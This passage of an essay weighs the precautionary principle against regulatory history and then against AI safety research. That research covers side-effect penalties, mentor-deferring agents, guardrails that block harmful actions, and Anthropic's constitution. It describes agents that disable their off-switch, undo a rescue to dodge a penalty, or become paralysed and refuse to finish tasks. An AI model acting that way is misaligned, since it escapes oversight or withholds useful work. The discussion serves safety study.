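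In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to treat years of funding for Tellico as an implied exemption, because a spending bill does not normally repeal another law. The dam's supporters went back to Congress and in 1979 wrote an explicit exemption into a spending bill. President Carter signed it in September, and TVA closed the gates in November. The veto had lasted less than three years from the appeals court's order.

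The snail darter survived. The fish that TVA had moved bred successfully, biologists found others elsewhere, and the government took the species off the endangered list in 2022. The prediction of extinction was based on a mistaken belief about where the fish lived, which the Supreme Court did not test because nobody had challenged the Secretary's findings. The farmland and the Cherokee sites, which section 7 did not protect, are still under water.

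The fish may not be a separate species. Ghezelayagh and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon* that it is a population of the stargazing darter, which scientists had described in 1886. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Tiny, Endangered Fish Delayed a Dam's Construction in the 1970s* traces the research to 2015, when a former TVA biologist thought he saw a snail darter far outside its known range. The team then compared the fish's anatomy and genes.

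Thomas Near, a Yale biologist on the team, has suggested that people classed the fish as a species to help conservation. Plater strongly objects. The study cannot establish anyone's motives, and Near himself offers an innocent explanation, which is that scientists in the 1970s were not combining genetic and physical evidence in this way. A Smithsonian Institution panel had also checked Etnier's description before he published it.

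The new classification might not have saved the dam, because the Act can also protect a subspecies or a distinct population, as Legal Planet's *What is a species* (2025) points out. The researchers say they don't know whether the snail darter would qualify. Still, when a law lets no benefit outweigh the protection of a category, people who want the benefit have a strong reason to dispute what belongs in that category.

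### The committee after Tellico

The committee met rarely after that. In 1992 it exempted some federal timber sales in Oregon despite the risk to the northern spotted owl, which is still listed as threatened. According to Davenport (2026), of the campaign group Defenders of Wildlife, an appeals court held that secret White House contacts with committee members were illegal, because the public is entitled to attend the committee's meetings and see its records. Two months later the agency selling the timber withdrew its request for the exemption.

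The committee did not meet again for more than thirty years, until 31 March 2026. It took about 15 minutes to exempt oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico, according to *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). A year earlier, federal fisheries scientists had found that the operations could jeopardise the survival of Rice's whale, an endangered species of which only about 50 remain.

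The committee used section 7(j) instead of the ordinary route. That section covers exemptions that the Secretary of War, formerly the Secretary of Defense, finds necessary for national security. Beveridge & Diamond's *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2026) notes that this was its first use. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told the meeting that after such a finding the committee "shall grant" the exemption. The news site Deceleration reported that the finding was not made public.

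On Burgum's reading, the Act ranks species above money and national security above species, and nobody weighs national security against other interests. The ordinary route to an exemption requires evidence about alternatives, a comparison of benefits and the agreement of five members, while the security route requires only one official's finding. The security exemption also covered a whole industry across a large area of sea, whereas Tellico had concerned a single dam. An override may be necessary for emergencies that legislators can't foresee, but one based on so little evidence can undo the protection that the strict rule was supposed to give.

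Neither route takes into account that wrongly refusing an exemption is easier to correct than wrongly granting one. Congress reversed the committee's refusal to exempt Tellico within a year of the vote. If the Gulf exemption helps to wipe out Rice's whale, withdrawing it afterwards will not bring the species back.

The Trump administration has also proposed rule changes under the Act that would make it easier for officials to consider economic effects when deciding whether and how to protect a species, according to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026). Officials could then weigh costs before the prohibition applied, as well as when somebody asked for an exemption from it.

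## Has regulation erred more by caution or by delay?

Sunstein's argument that strong precaution forbids every option is a point of logic, so history can't settle it. But many critics also make the factual claim that precautionary governments restrict harmless things and lose useful ones. Defenders reply that governments have usually acted too late. Researchers have tried to count both kinds of mistake, and much of their disagreement is about what to count.

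### A century of asbestos

Asbestos is the standard example of delay. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain began to regulate the dust in 1931. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that heavily exposed workers were far more likely to die of lung cancer. Britain banned the last form in common use in 1999, 101 years after the inspector's report.

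The *Late lessons* study of 2001 contained 14 case histories, including the contamination of the Great Lakes and mad cow disease. They show that long and deadly delays happen, but not how often, because the study included only cases of delay. The European Environment Agency published a second volume in 2013. In it, Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports that the first volume's editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but no suitable ones emerged.

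The 14 histories also don't all support the same lesson. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales*, an article about the first volume, accepts that governments ignored sound warnings about asbestos. A rule of acting on early warnings would have saved many asbestos workers, but it would have done nothing about chlorofluorocarbons, whose effect on the ozone layer came as a surprise. Even a duty to prove safety might have let them through, since manufacturers would have tested for harms already known.

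### Eighty-eight complaints

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for cases of excessive caution in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 alleged false alarms of the kind critics of precaution complain about by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and by interviewing people in industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They compared each case with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), or with national reviews and journal articles where no international review existed.

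A case had to pass two tests to count as a false alarm. Regulators must have restricted something or taken some other protective measure, and paying for more research was not enough. Later evidence must also have given at least "high confidence", which meant 67 per cent or more, that the suspected danger was not real. The 88 cases divide as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
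| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 American manufacturers had to state this on the label. Scientists later concluded that it does not cause bladder cancer in people. In another of the four cases, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a plant disease to ruin the harvest for a second year. A third case was the slow approval of food irradiation.

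The remaining false alarm led to deaths. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. Because the virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. No pandemic came, but about 40 million Americans received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over reports that it might cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The disease affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

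Ford may still have been right to act. The programme and the lawsuits after it cost roughly $225 million. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost $7 billion and killed about 70,000 people. If vaccination could have prevented a repeat, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3 per cent, even without counting the lives. Ford's officials had good reasons for thinking the chance was higher.

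Ford had a more cautious option, though. A member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs of a pandemic were clearer. This would have let the government decide later whether to vaccinate, whereas nobody can undo an injection. A few members discussed the idea during a break and rejected it because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people fell ill. In the 1957 pandemic, only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the big outbreaks began.

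### What counts as a real risk

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputes the strong support that four false alarms out of 88 appears to give precaution, and argues that the study found so few because it classified risks as real too readily. Regulators often make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example about how much contaminated soil children swallow. Cox says the study treated such assumptions as evidence that the danger existed, and treated disputed statistical associations as established causes.

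The study's list supports some of this. It counts monosodium glutamate, a common flavour enhancer, as a real risk. It also counts acid rain, because it had damaged some highly sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although scientists had found no harm to most American forests. That risk is real, but critics had complained that the response was out of proportion, and a finding of some harm doesn't answer that complaint.

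The 32 unsettled cases could also change the count of false alarms considerably. A substance can remain in that group for decades because it is very hard to show that something never causes harm. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed just one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If half of the unsettled cases were shown to be harmless, and regulators had acted on all of them, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 20.

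The bigger problem is that most of the cases came from four works, so the study measures how many of the critics' complaints its authors upheld. Measuring how often precaution is a mistake would require a sample of precautionary rules. A drug or crop that nobody developed because the approval process looked hopeless would probably not have prompted a complaint. The study also has no matching count of misses, so its conclusion that false alarms are much rarer than misses goes beyond its data.

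Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their list so that others could try. The study does show that critics often cite bad examples, since eleven of the supposed cases of excessive regulation involved no regulation.

Regulators can also sometimes avoid both mistakes, as they did with nitrites. These preservatives stop bacon and ham from causing botulism, but can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. American officials considered a ban in the 1970s. Instead, in 1978, they lowered the permitted amount and made producers add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, almost all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the cancer-causing chemicals, and the protection against botulism remained.

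### Steel's argument from past mistakes

Steel uses this history to defend the principle, arguing that long and harmful delays in dealing with environmental problems are common, while rushes into unnecessary and seriously harmful regulation are rare. If regulators err mostly by delay, a rule that pushes them to act earlier should improve their decisions. The argument allows for many needless rules, provided that few of them do serious damage.

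A pattern in past mistakes is better evidence if something explains it, and Hansen and Tickner offer several explanations. Companies often assess the risks of their own products, and assessors tend to treat unidentified hazards as posing no risk. An agency that admits to a problem has to act on it and may face a lawsuit from the industry. These pressures remain, so there is some reason to expect more delays.

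Steel's argument still depends on how cautious the regulatory system already is. Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's book, objects that Steel would apply precaution to the scientific assessment of a product, to the choice of a decision method and to the decision itself. The same possible harm could then count against the product two or three times. A regulator whose scientists already lean towards finding danger needs less additional precaution.

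A precautionary policy can be easy to repeal and still have permanent effects, so the claim that excessive caution is easy to reverse is only partly true. Officials stopped the swine flu programme within a year, but stopping it did not cure the people it had harmed. Steel himself treats irreversibility as "a red flag that signals the necessity of careful deliberation before proceeding", which is a much weaker response than a veto. Manson points out that Steel seems to call any damage irreversible if it takes a long time to repair. By that definition, some precautions cause irreversible damage too.

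### Deaths from closing nuclear power stations

The most serious evidence against precaution comes from what two countries did after an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that people then used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimate that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did.

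This result is striking, but the deaths from cold should be compared with the deaths that another accident might have caused, multiplied by its probability, rather than with deaths from the accident that had already happened. Stopping the other reactors could only prevent a future accident. The finding does establish that the shutdown caused deaths, so it was not simply the safe choice. Even with the reactors off, the government could have prevented some of those deaths by helping people pay for heating.

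Germany closed ten of its seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) tried to work out what would have happened if it hadn't. Comparing Germany before and after the closures would be misleading, because renewable capacity more than doubled over the same period and the wholesale price of electricity fell by about 40 per cent. Jarvis and colleagues instead trained an algorithm on hourly data about power stations, demand, weather and fuel prices to predict how much each station would produce in each hour, with and without the closures. They found that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, then estimated how the extra air pollution affected people living near the power stations.

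Their working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) gives the breakdown:

- Air pollution killed 1,100 more people a year. At $7.9 million per life, that is $8.7 billion.
- Power stations emitted 36 million more tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $50 a tonne, that is $1.8 billion.
- Electricity cost $1.6 billion more.

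The benefits from lower accident risk and savings on nuclear waste came to about $3 for each megawatt-hour the reactors no longer produced, or less than $200 million a year.

All of these prices are open to dispute, but halving the value of a life would still leave a cost of almost $8 billion, and the figure for deaths leaves out people in neighbouring countries. Jarvis and colleagues lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the later journal version, with most of it still from deaths caused by air pollution. The pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet blames the closure of all seventeen reactors for 19,200 premature deaths.

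The benefit is harder to estimate than the cost, because it depends on the chance of a disaster. Suppose a major accident would cost €500 billion. To justify a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closures would have to prevent such an accident once every 63 to 167 years. That seems very frequent for ten reactors, but estimates of nuclear risk have varied enormously. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1975 American report that put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, which was far less severe, between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. Someone who distrusts all such estimates could still defend the closures, but would have to accept about a thousand deaths a year to avoid a danger of unknown size.

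According to the Toulouse School of Economics, the German government did not assess costs and benefits before deciding to close the country's nuclear plants. The European Commission recommends such an assessment in its guidance on precaution, so the closures are a better argument against unconditional precaution than against the Commission's version. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the closures.

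Hansen and Tickner would not have counted the German nuclear closures as a false alarm in their study of 88 cases, because nuclear accidents are a real danger. They asked whether a risk existed, while Jarvis and colleagues asked whether removing it did more harm than good. The answer to both questions can be yes, so a count of false alarms may leave out the most harmful kind of excessive caution, in which people escape a real danger by accepting a worse one.

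### Food that nobody irradiated

Caution can also do harm by keeping a useful technology off the market. Irradiating food kills bacteria and insects and makes the food last longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the treatment for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon in 1963. It withdrew permission for bacon in 1968, after studies in which animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and gave no more approvals until the 1980s. In 1981 a WHO review concluded that food treated with normal doses was safe to eat.

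Hansen and Tickner think the original withdrawal was reasonable but the later reluctance was not. They quote estimates that food poisoning cost the United States up to $5.3 billion a year, and that irradiating a tenth of its poultry would have saved up to $50 million. The US Department of Agriculture put the benefits at between 2.2 and 2.8 times the costs, though nobody has a complete estimate of the losses from the delay.

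They argue that the loss was small because cleaner farms and factories could have prevented the same illnesses. But the $5.3 billion estimate dates from 1993, so these alternatives had not solved the problem by then. A better reason to doubt that regulators did much damage is that shoppers didn't want irradiated food even after the FDA allowed it. Caution prevents less benefit than it seems to if people would have refused the product anyway.

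### Did Europe seize up?

If the principle paralyses governments, the effect should be visible in the European Union, which wrote it into its treaty. Many writers have compared European and American rules, but they have tended to choose famous cases such as genetically modified food.

In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) compared European and American regulation of 100 risks chosen at random. They drew the sample from 2,878 distinct risks to health, safety or the environment, which they had compiled from 403 published lists with almost 12,000 entries. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly. On average they found no significant difference. There was some evidence of a modest shift towards greater strictness in Europe after about 1990, but the most common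 pattern was no change.

An essay in The Regulatory Review describes a much clearer shift. Until about 1990, American standards in areas such as pesticides, car emissions and new drugs tended to be stricter than European ones, and after that European standards tended to be stricter. Both accounts could be right if policy changed for the best-known risks and stayed the same for most others. The random sample gives every risk equal weight, so a change in climate policy counts no more than a change in the rules for a minor workplace hazard. It also drew mainly on academic lists, most of them American. The sample is a much better guide to how governments treat ordinary risks than a handful of famous cases, but it could easily miss a shift in the few decisions that matter most.

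*The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014), which summarizes a later book edited by Wiener, Hammitt and others, concludes that both Europe and the United States apply precaution occasionally and selectively. This fits Sunstein's point that people notice some risks and overlook others. It also suggests that no government has applied the strong principle to everything, so his argument that it would lead to paralysis is untested.

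The comparison undermines the idea that adopting the principle makes a government much stricter in general. It doesn't show whether either side had the right amount of regulation, because the scores would look the same if Europe and the United States were equally overcautious or equally lax.

### Dangers without a track record

Counting past mistakes works best for hazards like asbestos, which harmed many people over many years and left survivors who could study the causes. It works badly for rare disasters, because good precautions against them usually look unnecessary afterwards.

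Suppose a government faces 20 unrelated threats, each with a 5 per cent chance of being real and each potentially harmful enough to justify precautions. If it takes precautions against all 20, on average 19 will turn out to have been unnecessary. The government would look far too cautious in a study of false alarms, even though its decisions were sensible. A government that ignored all 20 threats would have a 36 per cent chance of suffering no harm, and might then be praised for staying calm.

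A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 300 comparable technologies had caused no catastrophe, the risk from each could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The record is even weaker evidence about human extinction, because anyone alive to consult it will find no earlier cases, however high the risk was.

The benefits of an unprecedented technology are no easier to estimate. Economists could estimate what food irradiation might have saved because they had figures for food poisoning and could test the treatment. Nobody has comparable data on what superintelligent AI would do for medicine, and the 1,400-year life expectancy Bostrom uses is an assumption about what success would bring.

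The causes of past errors may be more useful than the totals. People who profit from a project tend to underrate its dangers, and frightened governments tend to overlook the dangers of the alternative. Both could happen with a technology that has no track record. But the governments in these studies chose their precautions case by case and could settle for a warning label or a lower dose. An evaluator that had to refuse every irreversible AI plan would have no such choice, so the modest harm done by most past precautions is poor evidence that its refusals would be harmless.

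## Do irreversibility tests for AI agents meet the same objections?

AI researchers faced a similar dispute in the late 2010s, when they tried to stop artificial agents from doing lasting damage. Most worked with *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Designers usually leave something out of the reward. If a robot earns points only for carrying a box across a room, it loses no points for breaking a vase on the way.

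Designers can correct a badly written reward once they see the results, but Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* that the correction comes too late if the robot has already wrecked expensive equipment. They wanted agents to keep options open while people worked out what they should have asked for, which is similar to the reasoning behind quasi-option value.

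The simplest rule is a veto, under which the agent may never make its starting state unreachable. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, reject this rule because the agent could then never make an omelette, however much somebody wanted one. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

total reward = task reward − β × (deviation from the baseline)

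The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, and β sets the penalty's weight. With a suitable β, the agent walks round the vase, which takes only a few extra steps, but still breaks the eggs. A penalty is therefore not absolute, as a veto is. But somebody has to choose β, and so decide how much to give up to avoid a permanent change. Munthe made the same complaint about Steel's safety targets.

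### Counting the futures an agent closes off

Krakovna and colleagues start with a measure, R(x; y), of how easily an agent can get from state x of the world to state y. R is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it never can. In another version, R also falls the longer it takes to get there. The obvious penalty is 1 − R(current state; baseline), which measures the difficulty of returning to the baseline. But any irreversible act raises this penalty to its maximum, so it gives an agent that has broken one of a hundred vases no reason to spare the rest.

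Their alternative is *relative reachability*, the average loss of access to every possible state:

penalty = average over all states s of max[R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0]

Suppose a room contains two vases and nothing else can change. The room has four possible states, all reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves two reachable states, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both leaves one, so the penalty is 0.75. If the agent breaks them one at a time and is penalized at each step only for the latest break, the penalties are 0.5 and then 0.25. The total is the same, so the agent can't reduce the penalty by doing the damage in small steps.

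The penalty rises with the damage, but not in proportion. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first still adds 0.5 to the penalty, and breaking the other ninety-nine adds slightly less than 0.5 in total, because the average is taken over states, not vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value. That would help, but it brings back the need to know what people value, which the penalty was supposed to reduce.

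Turner and colleagues measure what the agent could still achieve. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most the agent could expect to score on goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(nothing) the most it could expect after doing nothing for one step. The method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses these formulas:

penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

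total reward for a = task reward − λ × penalty(a) / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals. It could score 10, 6 and 4 on them if it did nothing, and 10, 2 and 6 if it pushed a crate into a corner. The changes add up to 0 + 4 + 2 = 6, which is 0.3 of the do-nothing total of 20. Turner and colleagues multiply this penalty by λ, which they normally set at 0.67, so the push would reduce the agent's reward by about 0.2.

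The researchers tested the method in small simulated grid worlds. Five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour, though none mentioned crates or people. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between the ability to reach one goal and the ability to reach many others, since wrecked equipment makes almost any goal harder to reach. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect the future without first agreeing on what is good.

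The same experiments also produced paralysis. In most of the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing more. The penalty for finishing therefore equaled the total it was divided by, leaving a net reward of 1 − λ. With λ above 1, that reward was negative, and the agents never finished the job. Sunstein's objection applies only at some settings. Designers can lower λ until the agent does something useful, but if they lower it too far, it causes damage again.

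### The sushi and the vase

Both formulas compare the agent's world with a baseline, and the choice of baseline turned out to matter more than the choice of formula.

Krakovna and colleagues first measured change against the starting state. In one of their grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. But because eating the sushi can't be undone, an agent penalised for departing from the starting state takes the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is this *interference*, agents with either penalty scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

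The next candidate baseline was inaction, the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But in another grid world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent incurs a penalty at every later step. The agent does best by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt. Most versions with this baseline did that and scored 0, against 0.98 for an agent with no penalty. One form of relative reachability avoided this *offsetting* because it ignored travel time and counted only losses, and rescuing a vase puts no state out of reach.

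Turner and colleagues introduced a third baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adopted. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by reversing it. The designers also have to project the effects of both acting and doing nothing, because putting a vase on a moving belt looks harmless until the vase reaches the end.

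Turner and colleagues ran variants of their method in five grid worlds, each with a different temptation:

| Agent | Spares the crate | Avoids hitting a person | Leaves its off-switch alone | Leaves the vase rescued | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
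| Inaction at each step, counting losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction at each step, counting gains and losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The penalty counts gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that disables the switch can achieve more than one that people have turned off, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting gains can also obstruct desirable changes. It would penalize an agent for building a bridge as well as for demolishing one.

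The baseline also determines whether harm from refusal counts. If the agent stands by, a person eats the sushi in one world and a vase breaks in the other. Both events count against the agent when the baseline is the starting state, but neither does when it is inaction. The cases differ because someone wanted the sushi eaten, but the formulas cannot distinguish them because both events are irreversible.

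Suppose a plan would stop an epidemic that is about to kill a million people. If outcomes are compared with today's world, refusing the plan leads to a million irreversible deaths. If they are compared with what would happen under inaction, refusal gets no penalty, and the attainable-utility penalty falls on the plan because it changes so much. A designer who chooses the inaction baseline exempts refusals, as Sachs does, but builds the exemption into a formula, where nobody has to defend it.

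Doing nothing is not always neutral either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so an agent judged against doing nothing is not penalised for spilling it. A better default would be to follow the road, but they don't know how to define such a default for every task. The problem would be worse for an AI system already running a power grid, because people could not expect the grid to carry on as before if they refused the system's next action.

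*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) revives attainable utility preservation and adjusts λ while the agent works, which gives a mathematical guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes. That answers the complaint that λ is arbitrary, at least for mistakes people can survive. A guarantee of a very low rate could still allow one extinction in a million decisions.

### Asking a mentor

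Penalties rely on the agent's ability to predict what its actions will do. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that must choose between two actions, with no way to tell which leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever. They call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. As in Holm and Harris's precautionary paradox, the only way to get the evidence is to take the risk.

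Most machine learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible, and that the alternative is to let the agent ask for help.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent of this kind. It keeps a large collection of models of how the world might work and updates its confidence in each. If its designers make it "95% pessimistic", it considers the most probable models, adding them in order until they cover more than 95 per cent of its confidence. It then judges each policy by whichever of those models is worst for that policy, which is maximin with the least likely possibilities removed. For example, if it gives 70 per cent to model A, 26 per cent to model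 B and 4 per cent to model C, it considers only A and B. A bold policy worth 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B counts as 0.2, so the agent prefers a modest policy worth 0.5 under both.

At every step the agent also estimates how well its mentor would do, using models of the world and the mentor that it draws at random from its beliefs. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over when every available policy has a worst case of zero. Sunstein's regulator is in much the same position, with every option forbidden. Cohen and Hutter's agent resolves this by leaving the decision to the mentor.

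They prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of calling on the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given kind of event. For any such event, the agent's collection includes a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. No evidence can count against that model before the event happens. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering the model, its worst-case reward for causing the event is always zero.

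The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where β is now the degree of pessimism and w the agent's initial confidence in that gloomy model. If w is 1 in 1,000, a 95 per cent pessimistic agent has no guarantee at all, because the formula gives a negative number. A 99 per cent guarantee would need a β of 0.99999.

The theorem partly solves the problem of ignorance, since the designers don't have to be able to describe the catastrophe. But it requires the agent's collection of models to include the true model of the world. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that a collection large enough to make that likely is far too large to compute with.

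Cohen and Hutter assume very little about the mentor's skill, but their safety result is useful only if people trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe. The mentor chooses an action and never has to assess the agent's plan, which is an advantage when the agent is cleverer than the people who would judge it. They observe that a mentor might not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one too complicated for the mentor to carry out by accident.

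But the theorem also covers good events that have never happened. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would have left the first eradication of a disease to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's agent is therefore open to the objection that precaution blocks improvements. It also tests whether an event is new, not whether it is permanent, so it gives no protection against felling an ancient forest if somebody has felled one before.

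Plaut and colleagues prove a related result for an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent acts on its own only if its situation is close to one in which its mentor chose the same action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. They assume that advice from one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and that the added danger grows no faster than the difference between the two.

Over a long enough period, the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The total risk of catastrophe that the agent adds to the mentor's also approaches zero. This is a stronger result than a low risk per decision, which can still add up, as it did for the evaluator approving a thousand plans a day.

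The agent has to ask a great many questions, however. Over T steps, the number grows roughly in line with T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If we ignore the constants, a million steps would require:

| Dimensions | Questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

A plan to reshape an economy would need far more than 100 dimensions, so the agent would ask for help almost constantly. Plaut and colleagues accept that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, though they expect that the agent would ask considerably fewer questions if it were given some data at the start. The algorithm also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method can do.

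These agents defer to a mentor who can make mistakes, and they are only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor would have done. If the mentor would have caused a disaster, an agent may cause it too without violating that guarantee. Deferring avoids both paralysis and reckless experiments by relying on competence that somebody already has, so it offers much less when nobody has ever carried out a plan like the one being considered.

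### Blocking actions that look too dangerous

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposes a check outside the agent. This "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for another system by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

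This guardrail tests for harm rather than irreversibility, so it avoids the veto's mistakes of allowing reparable disasters and blocking permanent benefits. But it needs a definition of harm, which the veto was meant to make unnecessary, and it has the same problems with setting a threshold.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reports a test of several such guardrails on a simple agent over 10,000 episodes. One guardrail "cheated" by using the true probabilities of harm, but the agent still died often when the guardrail allowed risks of up to 10 per cent per action. Ten actions just below that limit carry a combined risk of about 65 per cent. Another guardrail relied on the most alarming theory in a set classed as plausible. It tended to exaggerate the danger when the set was large, but when the set was small it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had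 a 50 per cent chance of causing harm.

A newer guardrail, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount compared with saying nothing. (The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm.) If the limit is 0.5, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the risk from 1 to 2 per cent, because the log-odds rise by 0.70. It allows an answer that raises the risk from 50 to 60 per cent, which adds ten times as much risk but raises the log-odds by only 0.41.

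Under this rule, an answer that reduces the danger always passes, however drastic it is. This answers part of Sunstein's objection, because the rule counts the risk of staying silent. But the guardrail never blocks silence, even when silence is dangerous. For those cases the paper calls for a separate analysis of the threshold. For agents it requires a cautious default action, which may be as hard to define as "following the road". A second limit, on the added risk from the whole deployment, addresses the way small risks accumulate.

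*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. No algorithm can decide this for a ban on writing any program that would ever erase a file, so a guard that enforced the ban without exception would also have to block infinitely many harmless programs. The proof doesn't establish how often such errors would occur in practice, and the paper warns against treating it as a reason to abandon guardrails. It also notes that a guardrail's exclusions can themselves create risk.

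### What developers tell their models

Developers of commercial AI models have also written rules in ordinary language. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, is used by Anthropic to train its Claude models and mostly asks for judgement. It tells Claude to consider how reversible a harm would be when deciding how severe it is, and to weigh that alongside its probability, the number of people affected and the benefits of acting. It also says that, even if asked, Claude should not take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm", a phrase close to the Rio Declaration's wording.

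Askell and Carlsmith are equally firm about the downsides of refusing, writing that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that too much caution is as real a risk as too much harm. Their examples of excessive caution include refusing a reasonable request because of very unlikely harms and checking in more often than a simple task requires. Sunstein's complaint that people look at the risks on only one side would not apply to a model that followed this advice.

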